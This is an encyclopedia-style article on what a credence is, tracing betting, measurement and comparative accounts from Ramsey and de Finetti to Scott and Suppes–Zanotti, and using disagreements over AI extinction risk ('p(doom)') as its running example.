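# Degrees of belief without bets: what a credence is when no wager could express it

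## Degrees of belief, bets and p(doom)

A credence, or degree of belief, is how strongly a person believes a proposition. It is usually given as a number from 0 (no confidence) to 1 (certainty). Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is possible but unlikely might have a credence of 0.3 in it. Theories of rational choice and much of statistics take such numbers for granted, but it is less clear what the numbers measure. A tradition dating from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s explains a credence by the odds at which the person would bet. Critics reply that a credence is a state of mind that exists without bets, and that bets are often a poor measure of it. They have offered several accounts of what that state is.

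The dispute makes little practical difference for rain, since anyone can bet on the weather and collect the next day, but it matters a great deal for events that would leave nobody to collect, such as human extinction caused by artificial intelligence. People now argue publicly about that possibility, and researchers and executives assign it probabilities under the name "p(doom)".

### Credence and the rules of probability

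*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an online textbook of decision theory, starts from the idea that a rational person is more confident of some propositions than of others. Propositions can therefore be ranked by how confident she is of them, and a number between 0 and 1 marks each one's place in the ranking. The textbook's example is a credence of about 0.8 that the 37 bus goes to Waverley station in Edinburgh, and of about 0.95 that buses run from Waverley to the airport.

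A credence in this sense is a person's degree of confidence, not a belief about a probability out in the world. The share of sixes in a long run of throws is the same for everybody, so if two people disagree about it, at least one of them is wrong. But if one person is more confident of a six than another, her credence is higher, whatever the die is like. This matters for AI because nobody has a run of past civilisations in which to count extinctions, and a degree of confidence does not need one. The philosopher Michael Titelbaum adds that degrees of confidence may exist, and play a role in the theory of choice, even if people rarely or never express them when they use the word "probability".

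Probabilism is the thesis that a rational person's credences obey the axioms of probability. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov gave the axioms their standard form in 1933. With Cr(A) for a person's credence in A, they are:

1. Cr(A) is at least 0 and at most 1. Nobody can be more than certain of rain, so 1.2 is not a possible credence.
2. If A is logically necessary, Cr(A) = 1. "It will rain tomorrow or it will not" gets 1 whatever the forecast.
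3. If A and B cannot both be true, Cr(A or B) = Cr(A) + Cr(B). A person with credence 0.2 that it will be 8°C at noon and 0.1 that it will be 12°C should have credence 0.3 that it will be one or the other.

Together, the axioms imply further rules, such as that the credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1. Rain and no rain exclude each other, so by the third axiom the two credences add up to the credence in "rain or no rain", which is 1 by the second axiom. A credence of 0.3 in rain therefore requires a credence of 0.7 in no rain. The axioms don't determine which pair of credences to hold, so 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for no rain would also satisfy them.

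People also have credences under a supposition. The conditional credence in A given B is Cr(A and B) divided by Cr(B), as long as Cr(B) is above 0. If someone has credence 0.6 in wind and 0.2 in wind together with snow, her credence in snow given wind is 0.2/0.6, or one third.

### Expected utility and the betting rate

Credences are used mainly to make decisions. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose carrying an umbrella is worth 6 to someone in any weather, while leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. If her credence in rain is 0.3, leaving it has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so she should leave it. If her credence rises to 0.5, the expected utility of leaving it falls to 5, and she should take it.

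Now suppose someone can pay 30 cents for a ticket worth 1 dollar if it rains and nothing otherwise. If she buys it, she gains 70 cents if it rains and loses 30 cents if it doesn't. If she has credence 0.3 in rain and cares only about the money, her expected gain is 0.3 × 70 − 0.7 × 30 = 0 cents. She would buy the ticket for less than 30 cents and sell one for more. Her betting rate is the price at which she would both buy and sell, divided by the prize. Here it is 0.30/1.00, or 0.3.

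That calculation started with the credence and derived the price from it. The betting interpretation reverses the order and defines the credence as the betting rate. The chapter on bets in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this to weighing. A balance and a standard kilogram give a clear meaning to the statement that a lump of iron has a mass of 2 kilograms, even though no numbers are written inside the iron. Offering someone tickets at various prices would do the same for numerical degrees of belief, and the price at which they are indifferent would correspond to the point of balance.

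On the rival measurement view, betting rates are evidence of credences rather than what defines them, just as thermometer readings are evidence of temperature. An exercise in the same chapter, borrowed from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, shows how a betting rate can misrepresent a credence. A traveller has £1.50, the bus costs £1.70, and the alternative is a 50-minute walk through the rain. A stranger offers to take the £1.50 and toss a coin, paying £1.70 on heads and nothing on tails. Accepting is sensible because £1.50 is not enough for the bus. The traveller then pays 88 percent of the prize for a bet on heads, despite having a credence in heads of one half.

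### What people mean by p(doom)

A person's p(doom) is their credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term circulated among AI researchers and on a few internet forums for years before it reached the general public. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was resigning from the AI company Anthropic, published a post accusing the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. By October the economist Tim Harford was calling the term "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026).

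People who give a p(doom) often have different events in mind. Some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 80 percent of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment by AI as doom. The sample is tiny and self-selected, but one participant's answers show how much the definition can matter. This person gave a 60 percent probability to disempowerment without mass loss of life, if artificial general intelligence arrives, and a much lower one to a catastrophe with mass loss of life. Their p(doom) is therefore high or fairly low depending on whether disempowerment counts as doom.

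Estimates also differ in their periods and conditions. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) lists three researchers' estimates of the probability of extinction: Hubinger's figure of over 10 percent within a decade, about 50 percent from Geoffrey Irving with no period stated, and a reported 70 percent within three years from Marcus Williams, on condition that there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Nobody can rank these as they stand. Someone who shared Williams's estimate and had credence 0.5 that there would be neither regulation nor a slowdown would have credence 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 in extinction within three years under those conditions, plus her credence that extinction would happen despite regulation or a slowdown.

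Surveys at least fix the wording of the question. In the survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI researchers each received one of three questions. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI systems, and the third added a limit of 100 years to the first. The 1,321 researchers who answered the first question disagreed widely. Their median answer was 5 percent, their mean was 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

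### Ana, Ben and the missing winnings

Ana and Ben are imaginary people who both use the definition with the time limit, so p(doom) is their credence that AI advances will cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, within the next 100 years. The term has that meaning below unless a source defines it differently. Ana's p(doom) is 10 percent, a credence of 0.1, and Ben's is 0.1 percent, a credence of 0.001. Each obeys the axioms, provided that Ana has credence 0.9 that no such catastrophe will happen and Ben has credence 0.999.

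The gap between them seems to matter for decisions that have nothing to do with gambling. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) considers extinction alone and writes that if mathematicians could lower its probability by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million (one thousandth of the world's population). By Ben's figure, a cut of that size would remove the entire risk, while by Ana's a 9.9 percent risk would remain.

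Yet suppose that a credence is a betting rate. Ana should then pay up to 10 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if AI wipes out humanity, and Ben up to a tenth of a cent. But neither has a reason to pay anything, because if the ticket wins, nobody will be left to pay or collect the dollar. In other long-term bets, a dead bettor's winnings can go to her heirs, but extinction leaves no heirs. (Permanent disempowerment might leave survivors, though it is doubtful what use they would have for a dollar.) A reader's comment on Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), an essay against the term, notes that bold predictions turn easily into money in sport and insurance, whereas people who warn of doom do not expect to be around if they are right. Ana and Ben would both pay nothing for the ticket, so their betting rates are equal. If credences are betting rates, their disagreement about extinction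 may seem empty.

### Four questions about a credence

Complaints about p(doom) often combine several objections. King reports a common complaint, that it is "a made up, meaningless number, ungrounded in reality". A number can be ungrounded without being meaningless, and people tend to confuse both objections with two further questions.

Ana's credence has content only if something about her, apart from what she says, makes 10 percent true of her and 0.1 percent false. Stating a number is not enough, because a person can say "10 percent" because a friend said it and have no opinion at all. Kauk put the survey question without a time limit to 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and their median answer was 10.0 percent, the same as Ana's. Kauk cautions that model outputs are not beliefs.

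A credence may have content without having an exact value. Ana may be far more confident of catastrophe than Ben even though nothing about her settles whether her credence is 0.08, 0.10 or 0.13. She might say 10 percent on Monday and 7 percent on Thursday without having learned anything in between.

A credence might exist, and even have an exact value, although no bet or questionnaire could reveal it, just as a lump of iron would have its mass if nobody had ever built a balance. The betting interpretation rules this out because it treats a credence and the measurement of it as the same thing. On that interpretation, the missing winnings threaten the content of Ana's credence as well as anyone's chance of finding it out.

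A credence can have content and a fairly definite value without being well founded. A gambler who is 90 percent sure of red because black has come up five times running has such a credence. A casino could quickly measure it by offering him bets, but the evidence doesn't support it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has put the risk at 10 to 20 percent, told CNN, in remarks quoted by Axios, that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess from "gut feeling". He doubts the grounds for these estimates, but people can still have gut feelings, and one person's can be stronger than another's.

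### The rival accounts

The accounts of credence compete mainly over content: each has to say what makes Ana's state of mind differ from Ben's. The measurement view does not do this by itself, because it says what bets are evidence for and leaves open what a credence is. These are the main proposals:

- The betting interpretation: a credence is the person's betting rate.
- Comparativism: numerical credences are nothing beyond comparative confidence, which is being more, less or equally confident of one proposition than of another, with no numbers involved.
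- Interpretivism: a person's credences are those that the best overall interpretation of the person assigns.
- Functionalism: a credence is an inner state, and its causal role, meaning what produces it and what it produces, makes it the credence it is.
- Primitivism: nobody can define credence in more basic terms, or nobody needs to.
- Introspective accounts: a credence is a feeling of confidence, or something else that the person can notice from the inside.

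## Ramsey and de Finetti tie belief to bets (1926 to 1937)

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes argued that probability is a logical relation between propositions, which people can perceive much as they perceive that a conclusion follows from its premises. The French mathematician Émile Borel reviewed the book in 1924 and suggested a more practical way to measure how probable someone thinks a claim is, by offering him a bet on it. According to Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability*, only this review anticipated the definition of probability as degree of belief that Frank Ramsey gave two years later. Borel would offer the bet only to someone who voiced "a judgment capable of verification", as quoted by Karni (2017) in *States of nature and the nature of states*. Nobody can tell who has won a bet on a judgement that can't be verified.

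Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, was in his early twenties when he wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926. It was published in 1931, after his death. In it he objected that he did not perceive the logical relations Keynes described. *Ramsey's psychological theory of belief* (2006) points out that this is a psychological argument, and that Ramsey's own theory was psychological too. He wanted to know what it is to believe something to a certain degree, and he thought "degree of belief" had no precise meaning until someone explained how to measure it.

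### Feelings, actions and wagers

One might suppose that a stronger belief is a more intense feeling, so that Ana's sense of danger simply feels stronger than Ben's. Ramsey rejected this. It would be hard to put numbers on feelings, but his main objection was that people's firmest beliefs often come with practically no feeling, because nobody feels strongly about what they take for granted. Someone who sits down on a kitchen chair is nearly certain that it will hold, and usually feels nothing about it. Ramsey allowed that feelings of conviction might be interesting, but thought they mattered in practice only as possible causes of what people do. (Philosophers and psychologists have since reopened the question.)

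Ramsey proposed that the degree of a belief is a causal property of it, roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". The belief need not lead to any action. He observed that arsenic is poisonous even if nobody swallows it, because it would kill anyone who did. A belief would likewise guide action in suitable circumstances.

One of his examples involves no wager. A traveller at a crossroads thinks she knows the right road but isn't sure, and she sees someone across the fields whom she could ask. The further she would walk to ask, the less confident she must be. Suppose the right road is worth 10 units to her and the wrong one nothing, and the longest detour she would accept would take 2 units off that value. Asking then leaves her with 10 − 2 = 8 units. At that distance she is indifferent between asking and carrying on, so her credence in her chosen road is 8/10.

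Ramsey called betting, the established way to measure belief, fundamentally sound but insufficiently general and necessarily inexact. Some people enjoy gambling and others hate it, and the offer of a bet may itself change a person's opinion. A second £50 is also usually worth less to someone than the first. For example, £50 might be worth 2 units to a man and £100 only 3, with the value rising evenly up to £50. If he is sure that a coin is fair, a ticket paying £100 on heads is worth 1.5 units to him, the same as £37.50 in cash, so he would swap the ticket for that sum. An observer who divided the price by the prize would put his credence in heads at 0.375, although it is 0.5.

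### Ramsey's method of measurement

People's actions depend on their desires as well as their beliefs, so Ramsey proposed measuring the desires first, without using money, and then working out the credences. He assumed that people roughly maximise expected utility, at least when they choose deliberately. He knew that psychologists had abandoned this theory, but he thought it was close enough to the truth to be useful, as Newtonian mechanics still is.

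The method depends on finding a proposition whose truth or falsity does not matter to the person in itself. Ramsey called such propositions ethically neutral. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, reconstructs the whole procedure from Ramsey's rather sketchy remarks. With holidays as the outcomes, it runs as follows:

1. Find two outcomes that the person does not value equally. Suppose a woman prefers a week in Venice to a week at home.
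2. Find an ethically neutral proposition that she believes to degree 1/2. She does not care how a coin landed in a locked room. Offer her a choice between "Venice if heads, home if tails" and "home if heads, Venice if tails". If she is indifferent, her credence in heads must be 1/2, because if she thought heads more likely she would want Venice to go with heads.
3. Use the coin to build a scale of utility. Put home at 0 and Venice at 100. If she finds a week in Wales exactly as good as the coin gamble between Venice and home, Wales goes at 50. If she finds a day at the races exactly as good as a coin gamble between Wales and home, the races go at 25. Further gambles can divide the scale as finely as anyone likes.
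4. Use the scale to measure her credence in something else, such as the proposition that the local museum will open on Monday. Offer her Venice if it opens and home if it doesn't. If she finds this bet exactly as good as the day at the races, the bet is worth 25, a quarter of the way from home to Venice, and her credence is 0.25.

The last step follows from the rule for expected utility. Write P(p) for her credence in a proposition p, and U for utility. Then

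U(bet) = P(p) × U(win) + (1 − P(p)) × U(lose),

and rearranging gives

P(p) = (U(bet) − U(lose)) / (U(win) − U(lose)).

Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, calls this the betting formula. The choice of zero and unit doesn't affect the result. With home at 20 and Venice at 220, the races would be at 70, and (70 − 20)/(220 − 20) is again 0.25. For the man with the £100 ticket, the formula correctly gives a credence in heads of (1.5 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 0.5.

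Ramsey's derivation assumes that the credences in p and in not-p add up to 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* make explicit. This is awkward because Ramsey wanted to show that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, and his method of measuring them already assumed one consequence of those laws. On his account, anyone whose degrees of belief the procedure can measure will obey those laws.

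Ethically neutral propositions are another weak point. Ramsey's outcomes were entire courses of the world, and a complete description of the world already includes how the coin landed. He had to leave that detail out of some outcomes so that they could serve as prizes either way. Elliott argues that there may be no ethically neutral propositions, but also proves versions of Ramsey's theorem that don't need them, so this fault looks repairable. The experiment is harder to take literally, because Ramsey wrote that an experimenter would need to convince people that he had "the power of the Almighty" in order to offer them whole worlds.

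For Ana and Ben, Ramsey's approach improves on dollar bets but doesn't completely solve the problem. A week in Venice is no better than a dollar as a prize for being right about extinction. But a choice like the one at the crossroads could still show that their credences differ. They could be offered a precaution that requires a sacrifice but would certainly remove the whole risk of catastrophe. On a scale where catastrophe has utility 0 and a safe future 1,000, the future as it stands is worth 900 to Ana and 999 to Ben. Ana would therefore give up as much as 100 units for the precaution and Ben at most 1, and neither would have to collect anything after a catastrophe. However, somebody must first establish how bad each of them thinks a catastrophe would be. If Ben thought it a hundred times worse than Ana does, he would make the same sacrifice despite his lower credence.

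### De Finetti's definition

Bruno de Finetti, a young Italian mathematician, arrived at similar ideas without having read Ramsey, but he started much closer to feelings. In *Probabilism*, an essay that first appeared in Italian in 1931, de Finetti (1989) wrote that to call an event probable is to say how surprised we would be if it failed to happen. For him, probability in this everyday sense was a degree of doubt or conviction that we feel by instinct. He thought the textbook definition of probability, as the ratio of favourable to possible cases, supplied only a useful convention for assigning numbers. It mattered as little to the concept as the choice between centigrade and Fahrenheit matters to an analysis of how heat and cold feel. Also in 1931, he published axioms for judgements that one event is more probable than another, and these axioms do not mention money.

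Bets play a larger part in de Finetti's *On the Probability Concept* (1933). Whoever sets one of his "betting ratios" must be willing to buy or sell bets at that price. De Finetti considers a contest that can end in a win, a draw or a loss. If someone sets the ratios for these results at 0.40, 0.20 and 0.30, an opponent can buy a ticket that pays 100 lire on each result, spend a total of 90 lire, and be certain to collect 100. If the ratios are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.40, the opponent can sell the three tickets for 110 lire and pay out only 100. Only ratios that add up to 1 rule out a guaranteed profit for the opponent. Philosophers call this a Dutch book argument for the addition rule of probability, and it does not depend on a prior theory of what probability is.

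At this stage de Finetti still wrote that the ratios "somehow measure" the confidence a person feels, and that for a subjectivist the probability is the degree of belief. In lectures he gave in Paris in 1935 and published in 1937, he defined the measure of probability by a bet. A person has to name the rate p at which he would exchange a sum S, payable only if an event happens, for the certain sum pS. S may be positive or negative, so he does not know which side of the deal he will be on. The number p is, by definition, the measure of the probability he gives to the event.

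That sentence contains both "definition" and "measure", and de Finetti went on mixing the two. In the lectures he treats it as trivial and obvious that bets reveal a person's probabilities, yet he also calls the definition by bets "somewhat too concrete and perhaps artificial". Decades later he still wanted an operational definition of probability, by which he meant one based on a criterion for measuring it.

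### Definition or measurement

An operational definition explains a term by the procedure for applying it. Physics had made such definitions attractive. In 1905 Einstein explained what it means for two distant events to be simultaneous by describing how to compare clocks using light signals. Attention to this procedure exposed a mistake in a notion that had seemed perfectly clear, because it turned out that observers in relative motion can disagree about which events are simultaneous. The physicist Percy Bridgman turned this approach into a general doctrine in 1927, and de Finetti later named Einstein, Bridgman and Ernst Mach as inspirations. Many scientists saw subjective probability as vague psychology, and de Finetti probably hoped to answer them by defining it through prices, which are numbers that anyone can record.

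The trouble with defining credence by bets is that it leaves no room for error. A thermometer in direct sunlight may show 31°C when the air is at 24°C. If "temperature" meant whatever that thermometer showed, the air would be at 31°C and the reading would be correct. Similarly, suppose a man has credence 0.6 that a horse will win, but quotes 70 cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if it does, because he knows the buyer is a fan of the horse and will pay almost any price. On the measurement view he has overstated his credence by 0.1, but if the bet defines his credence, it is 0.7 and he cannot have overstated it.

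Berkovitz's *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* emphasises that de Finetti himself came to worry about this kind of strategic pricing. He also worried that money has diminishing value and that people may not care enough about small bets. None of these worries makes sense if the bet defines the probability. His eventual solution was a method with no opponent, in which a person names a number and is penalised by the square of its distance from 1 if the event happens, or from 0 if it doesn't. Someone with a credence of 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.49 = 0.25 if they name 0.7, and 0.24 if they name 0.6. If betting had defined probability, the new method would have changed the definition. Berkovitz finds no sign that de Finetti thought it did, and concludes that he had meant betting as a way to measure probability all along.

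This reading is persuasive for the later de Finetti, whose writings supply most of the evidence. It is less certain for the lectures of 1937, and Berkovitz concedes that de Finetti's wording sometimes suggests the other reading. Berkovitz thinks a bet cannot both measure a person's rough comparisons of probability and define the exact numbers. People often have no opinion about an event before someone offers them a bet on it, and even when they do, the resulting numbers may not match that opinion.

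De Finetti also kept Borel's restriction, and assigned probabilities only to events that someone could verify. On Berkovitz's reading, he did so because probabilities are tools for coping with uncertainty, and an expectation that nothing could ever confirm or contradict is useless as a tool. A bet on an unverifiable event is never settled, so no combination of such bets can produce a sure loss. Extinction fits this rule badly because nobody would be left to confirm it, although people alive in a hundred years could verify that the catastrophe Ana fears had not happened. De Finetti might still have allowed extinction a probability, since he considered "verifiable" a vague term and accepted highly idealised kinds of verification.

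The measurement view handles such cases more easily. The philosopher Jeffrey (2004) opens *Subjective Probability* with the question of whether there was once life on Mars. He imagines someone whose odds correspond to a probability of 0.1 for life and 0.001 for intelligent life, the same numbers that Ana and Ben have for catastrophe. This person should think one dollar is the right price for a ticket worth ten dollars if there was life on Mars. Jeffrey says that an exact probability "corresponds to" the value a person places on a ticket. But he doubts that the Martian ticket would be worth ten dollars to him even if there had been life, because he could not cash it unless the truth came out in his lifetime.

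He does not conclude that he has no probability for life on Mars. Prices plausibly represent some probabilities, such as those for lotteries and ball games, and he argues that the general laws of probability should be the same for planets. The comparison with thermometers supports him. Mercury freezes at about −39°C, so a mercury thermometer is useless in an Antarctic winter, but the air there still has a temperature. Likewise, the worthless ticket on extinction measures Ana's credence poorly, but that is no evidence that she lacks one. This argument assumes that there is something for a better instrument to measure. That assumption is easier to defend for temperature, because physicists can explain what temperature is without mentioning thermometers.

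### Whether Ramsey held the betting interpretation

Textbooks often pair Ramsey with de Finetti as founders of the betting interpretation, and "Truth and Probability" gives some support for this. In it, Ramsey tied the meaning of a degree of belief to its measurement. He also wrote that all our lives we are in a sense betting, and that whenever we go to the station, we bet that a train will really run.

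But a trip to the station has no price and no bookmaker. Ramsey plainly rejected the view that a credence is a betting rate in money, since he thought that such rates measure belief inexactly, and a definition cannot be inexact about what it defines. Elliott accordingly attributes the betting interpretation to de Finetti and groups Ramsey's view with related, more general ones that tie belief to preferences of every kind. Elliott also sees operationalist sympathies in Ramsey's 1926 essay, but considers it more charitable to read him as an early functionalist whose method of measurement specifies the causal role of a belief. Ramsey's remark about causal properties favours that reading, because it implies that a credence causes choices, and a cause must be distinct from its effects.

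In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey wrote that his essay was defective because it treated partial belief as something for a psychologist to define and measure. He replaced that account with one on which the laws of probability are a condition of consistency for people who act to maximise expected utility. He suggested that when a thinker says she believes something to degree 2/3, she is most naturally interpreted as saying that she is as confident of it as she is that one of two particular possibilities is true, when she considers three possibilities equally likely and knows that exactly one of them is true.

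## Numbers from comparisons of confidence (1931 to 1976)

In 1929 Ramsey explained a credence of 2/3 using only comparisons of confidence. De Finetti's 1931 axioms also rely on such comparisons. Mathematicians then spent decades working out when these comparisons determine a number.

The American mathematician Bernard Koopman thought that comparisons of confidence come before numbers. In a 1940 passage that Elliott (2020) quotes in *Comparativism and the Measurement of Partial Belief*, he complained that existing theories of probability all started from a number. For Koopman, such a number was "a mathematical construct" that people can derive from their comparisons, but only "under very special conditions". His view has some historical support. Ibeling, Icard and colleagues (2023) point out in *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* that people called things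 more or less likely for millennia before anyone calculated a probability.

### De Finetti's conditions

Write A ≿ B if a person is at least as confident of A as of B. If A ≿ B but not B ≿ A, she is more confident of A, written A ≻ B. If both hold, she is equally confident of the two, written A ~ B. Let ⊤ stand for a proposition that is true whatever happens, and ⊥ for a contradiction. De Finetti's conditions are then:

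1. Complete and transitive order: for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A, and if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. She has a view on every pair, and her views never run in a circle.
2. Non-triviality: ⊤ ≻ ⊥. She is more confident that it will rain or not rain than that it will do both.
3. Minimality: A ≿ ⊥ for every A. Nothing ranks below a contradiction.
4. Additivity: if C is incompatible with both A and B, then A ≿ B if and only if (A or C) ≿ (B or C). Suppose she is waiting for a parcel and is more confident that it will come on Monday than on Tuesday. She should then be more confident of "Monday or Friday" than of "Tuesday or Friday".

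Under the fourth condition, confidence behaves like weight on a balance, where adding equal amounts to both pans does not change which side is heavier.

A probability function agrees with a person's comparisons if it gives A at least as high a number as B exactly when A ≿ B. Comparisons that agree with some probability function must meet all four conditions. Additivity, for instance, holds because the function gives "A or C" the sum of the numbers for A and C, and "B or C" the sum of those for B and C, so the number for C cancels out when the two are compared. De Finetti conjectured, wrongly, that the converse also holds, so that any comparisons meeting the four conditions agree with some probability function. Konek's *Comparative Probabilities* cites a 1951 paper for the conjecture.

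### A raffle that breaks the conjecture

Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg disproved the conjecture in 1959 with an example that has five basic states, exactly one of which is true. The conjecture holds with four states or fewer, according to *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011).

A raffle can illustrate their result. Entrants a, b, c, d and e hold 7, 16, 2, 10 and 6 of the 41 tickets, and one ticket will win. A woman ranks every group of entrants by the number of tickets they hold, except that she is more confident that the winner will be a, c or d, who hold 19 tickets between them, than that it will be b or e, who hold 22.

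Her comparisons still meet all of de Finetti's conditions. No other group holds between 19 and 22 tickets, so these two groups are adjacent in the ranking and can be swapped without changing any other comparison. Additivity also allows the swap, because it applies only when two groups share a member who could be removed from both, or when someone outside both could be added to each. These two groups have no member in common and together include everyone.

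Yet no probability function agrees with her. The trouble lies in four of her comparisons, which have the same form as those in Konek's account of the 1959 example:

| She is more confident that the winner will be | than that it will be |
| --- | --- |
| d | a or c |
| b or c | a or d |
| a or e | c or d |
| a, c or d | b or e |

The first three comparisons follow the ticket counts (10 against 9, 18 against 17, and 13 against 12). If a probability function agreed with all four comparisons, the probabilities on the left would add up to more than those on the right. But a, c and d appear twice in each column, and b and e appear once in each, so the two totals must be equal.

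We can also see the fault without adding probabilities. If a wins, two propositions on the left are true and two on the right. If b wins, one on each side is true. Whoever wins, the two columns contain the same number of true propositions. She knows this, but in every row she is still more confident in the proposition on the left. The fault resembles the one in de Finetti's Dutch book argument, but it involves no bets.

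### Scott's stronger condition

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also worked out what de Finetti's list lacked, as van Eijck and Renne (2014) recount in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*. In 1964 the logician Dana Scott gave the missing condition a simpler form. Take two lists of propositions, A₁ to Aₙ and B₁ to Bₙ, and suppose that in every possible state the two lists contain the same number of true propositions. Scott's condition is:

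If Aᵢ ≿ Bᵢ for every i from 1 to n − 1, then Bₙ ≿ Aₙ.

In other words, if a person is at least as confident of the first list's proposition as of the second's in every pair but the last, they may not be more confident of the first list's proposition in the last pair. The woman at the raffle breaks this rule with lists of four propositions. *The Measurement of Belief* (Suppes 1974) shows that the rule also makes a separate transitivity condition unnecessary. The lists "A, B, C" and "B, C, A" contain the same propositions, so they always contain the same number of truths. If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, the rule applied to the last pair gives A ≿ C.

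Scott proved that when the number of states is finite, comparisons agree with at least one probability function if and only if they meet this condition along with completeness, non-triviality and minimality. Such a function gives each state a weight, so each comparison becomes an inequality between sums of weights. A theorem of linear algebra shows that either some set of weights satisfies all the inequalities, or some of the inequalities add up to a contradiction, possibly with a few counted more than once. In the second case, the clashing inequalities supply two lists that violate Scott's condition.

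The condition is unwieldy because it is an endless series of conditions, one for each length of list. Ibeling and colleagues prove that no finite set of axioms about comparisons could replace the series. Checking the condition is also laborious, because it concerns lists of pairs of events, and just ten basic states give 1,024 events and more than half a million pairs. Suppes, who had tried to measure people's beliefs in experiments, called the growth in the number of comparisons impressive even at ten states and unmanageable at thirty or more.

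*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* therefore reports that many people struggle to accept the condition as a basic norm of rationality, let alone as something a person must satisfy to have degrees of belief at all. The first doubt seems overstated. Konek explains the condition in a sentence: if two lists are bound to contain equally many truths, you can't find each item on one list more plausible than its counterpart on the other. Most people who saw the raffle table would probably agree that something had to change. The second doubt is harder to answer, since nobody has checked all their comparisons and most people's probably clash somewhere.

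### One function or many

Scott's theorem guarantees at least one agreeing function, but there may be more. Suppose Ana considers only whether an AI catastrophe will happen in the next 100 years. There are two states, and she ranks the four propositions about them like this:

⊤ ≻ no catastrophe ≻ catastrophe ≻ ⊥

Every probability function that gives catastrophe a number above 0 and below 0.5 agrees with this ranking, so infinitely many do. Ben's ranking is the same, so these comparisons alone show no difference between Ana's credence of 10 percent and Ben's of 0.1 percent.

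With more states, comparisons of confidence can determine exact probabilities. Suppose a father knows that one of his four children, Kit, Lou, Max and Ned, ate the last slice of cake. He is equally confident that it was Lou, that it was Max and that it was Ned. He is exactly as confident that it was Kit as that it was Lou or Max. A probability function that agrees with him must give Lou, Max and Ned the same number x, and Kit 2x. The four numbers add up to 1, so 5x = 1. The only probability function that agrees with him therefore gives Kit 2/5 and the others 1/5 each. This order comes from *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, a paper on what makes ratios of credences meaningful.

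The comparisons determine these values only if the numbers have to be probabilities. Squaring the number for every event would preserve the father's ranking, giving 4/25 for Kit and 1/25 for each of the others. But "Lou or Max" would then get 4/25, which is more than the sum of 1/25 for Lou and 1/25 for Max. People choose a scale on which the numbers for incompatible propositions add up, much as they choose a scale of length on which the length of two rods laid end to end is the sum of their lengths.

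The father's comparisons, unlike Ana's, determine the ratio of one state's probability to another's. The philosophers Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti found a general way to express this in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Existence of a Unique Measure Strictly Agreeing* (1976). They argue that earlier conditions had become so complicated because they dealt only with events, so they let people compare counts as well. They replace each event with a quantity that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Adding these quantities gives the number of events that happen. For example, a travel agent might expect more customers to go to Hawaii this year than to Acapulco without having an exact estimate for either place. She is comparing two counts, each a sum over many events of the form "this customer goes there".

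Now let X ≿ Y mean that a person expects the count X to be at least as high as the count Y. Suppes and Zanotti need five conditions:

1. The order of the counts is complete and transitive.
2. The count for a certain event ranks above the count for an impossible one.
3. No count ranks below the count for an impossible event.
4. X ≿ Y if and only if X + Z ≿ Y + Z.
5. If X ≻ Y, then for any counts V and W there is a whole number n, however large, such that nX + V ≿ nY + W. A real difference, repeated often enough, outweighs any head start.

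The fourth is de Finetti's additivity without the condition about incompatible propositions. Events can overlap because a count includes the overlap twice. This also rules out the woman's four comparisons in the raffle, since adding them together would mean that she expects one count to be higher than an identical count.

Suppes and Zanotti proved that a person's comparisons between events have an agreeing probability function exactly when they can be extended to counts in a way that satisfies all five conditions. Unlike Scott's published theorem, theirs also covers infinitely many states. They also claimed that this function is always unique, but Ana's two-state ranking is a counterexample. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* corrects this claim to say that the function is unique exactly when the comparisons can be extended in only one acceptable way.

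Only one set of numbers fits the father's comparisons. Kit counts for two Lous and all four children together count for five, so five copies of "Kit did it" must match two copies of a certainty, and his credence that Kit did it is 2/5. Many sets of numbers fit Ana's ranking. If nine copies of "catastrophe" match one copy of "no catastrophe", her credence in catastrophe is 0.1, because 9 × 0.1 = 0.9. If it takes 999 copies, her credence is 0.001, the same as Ben's.

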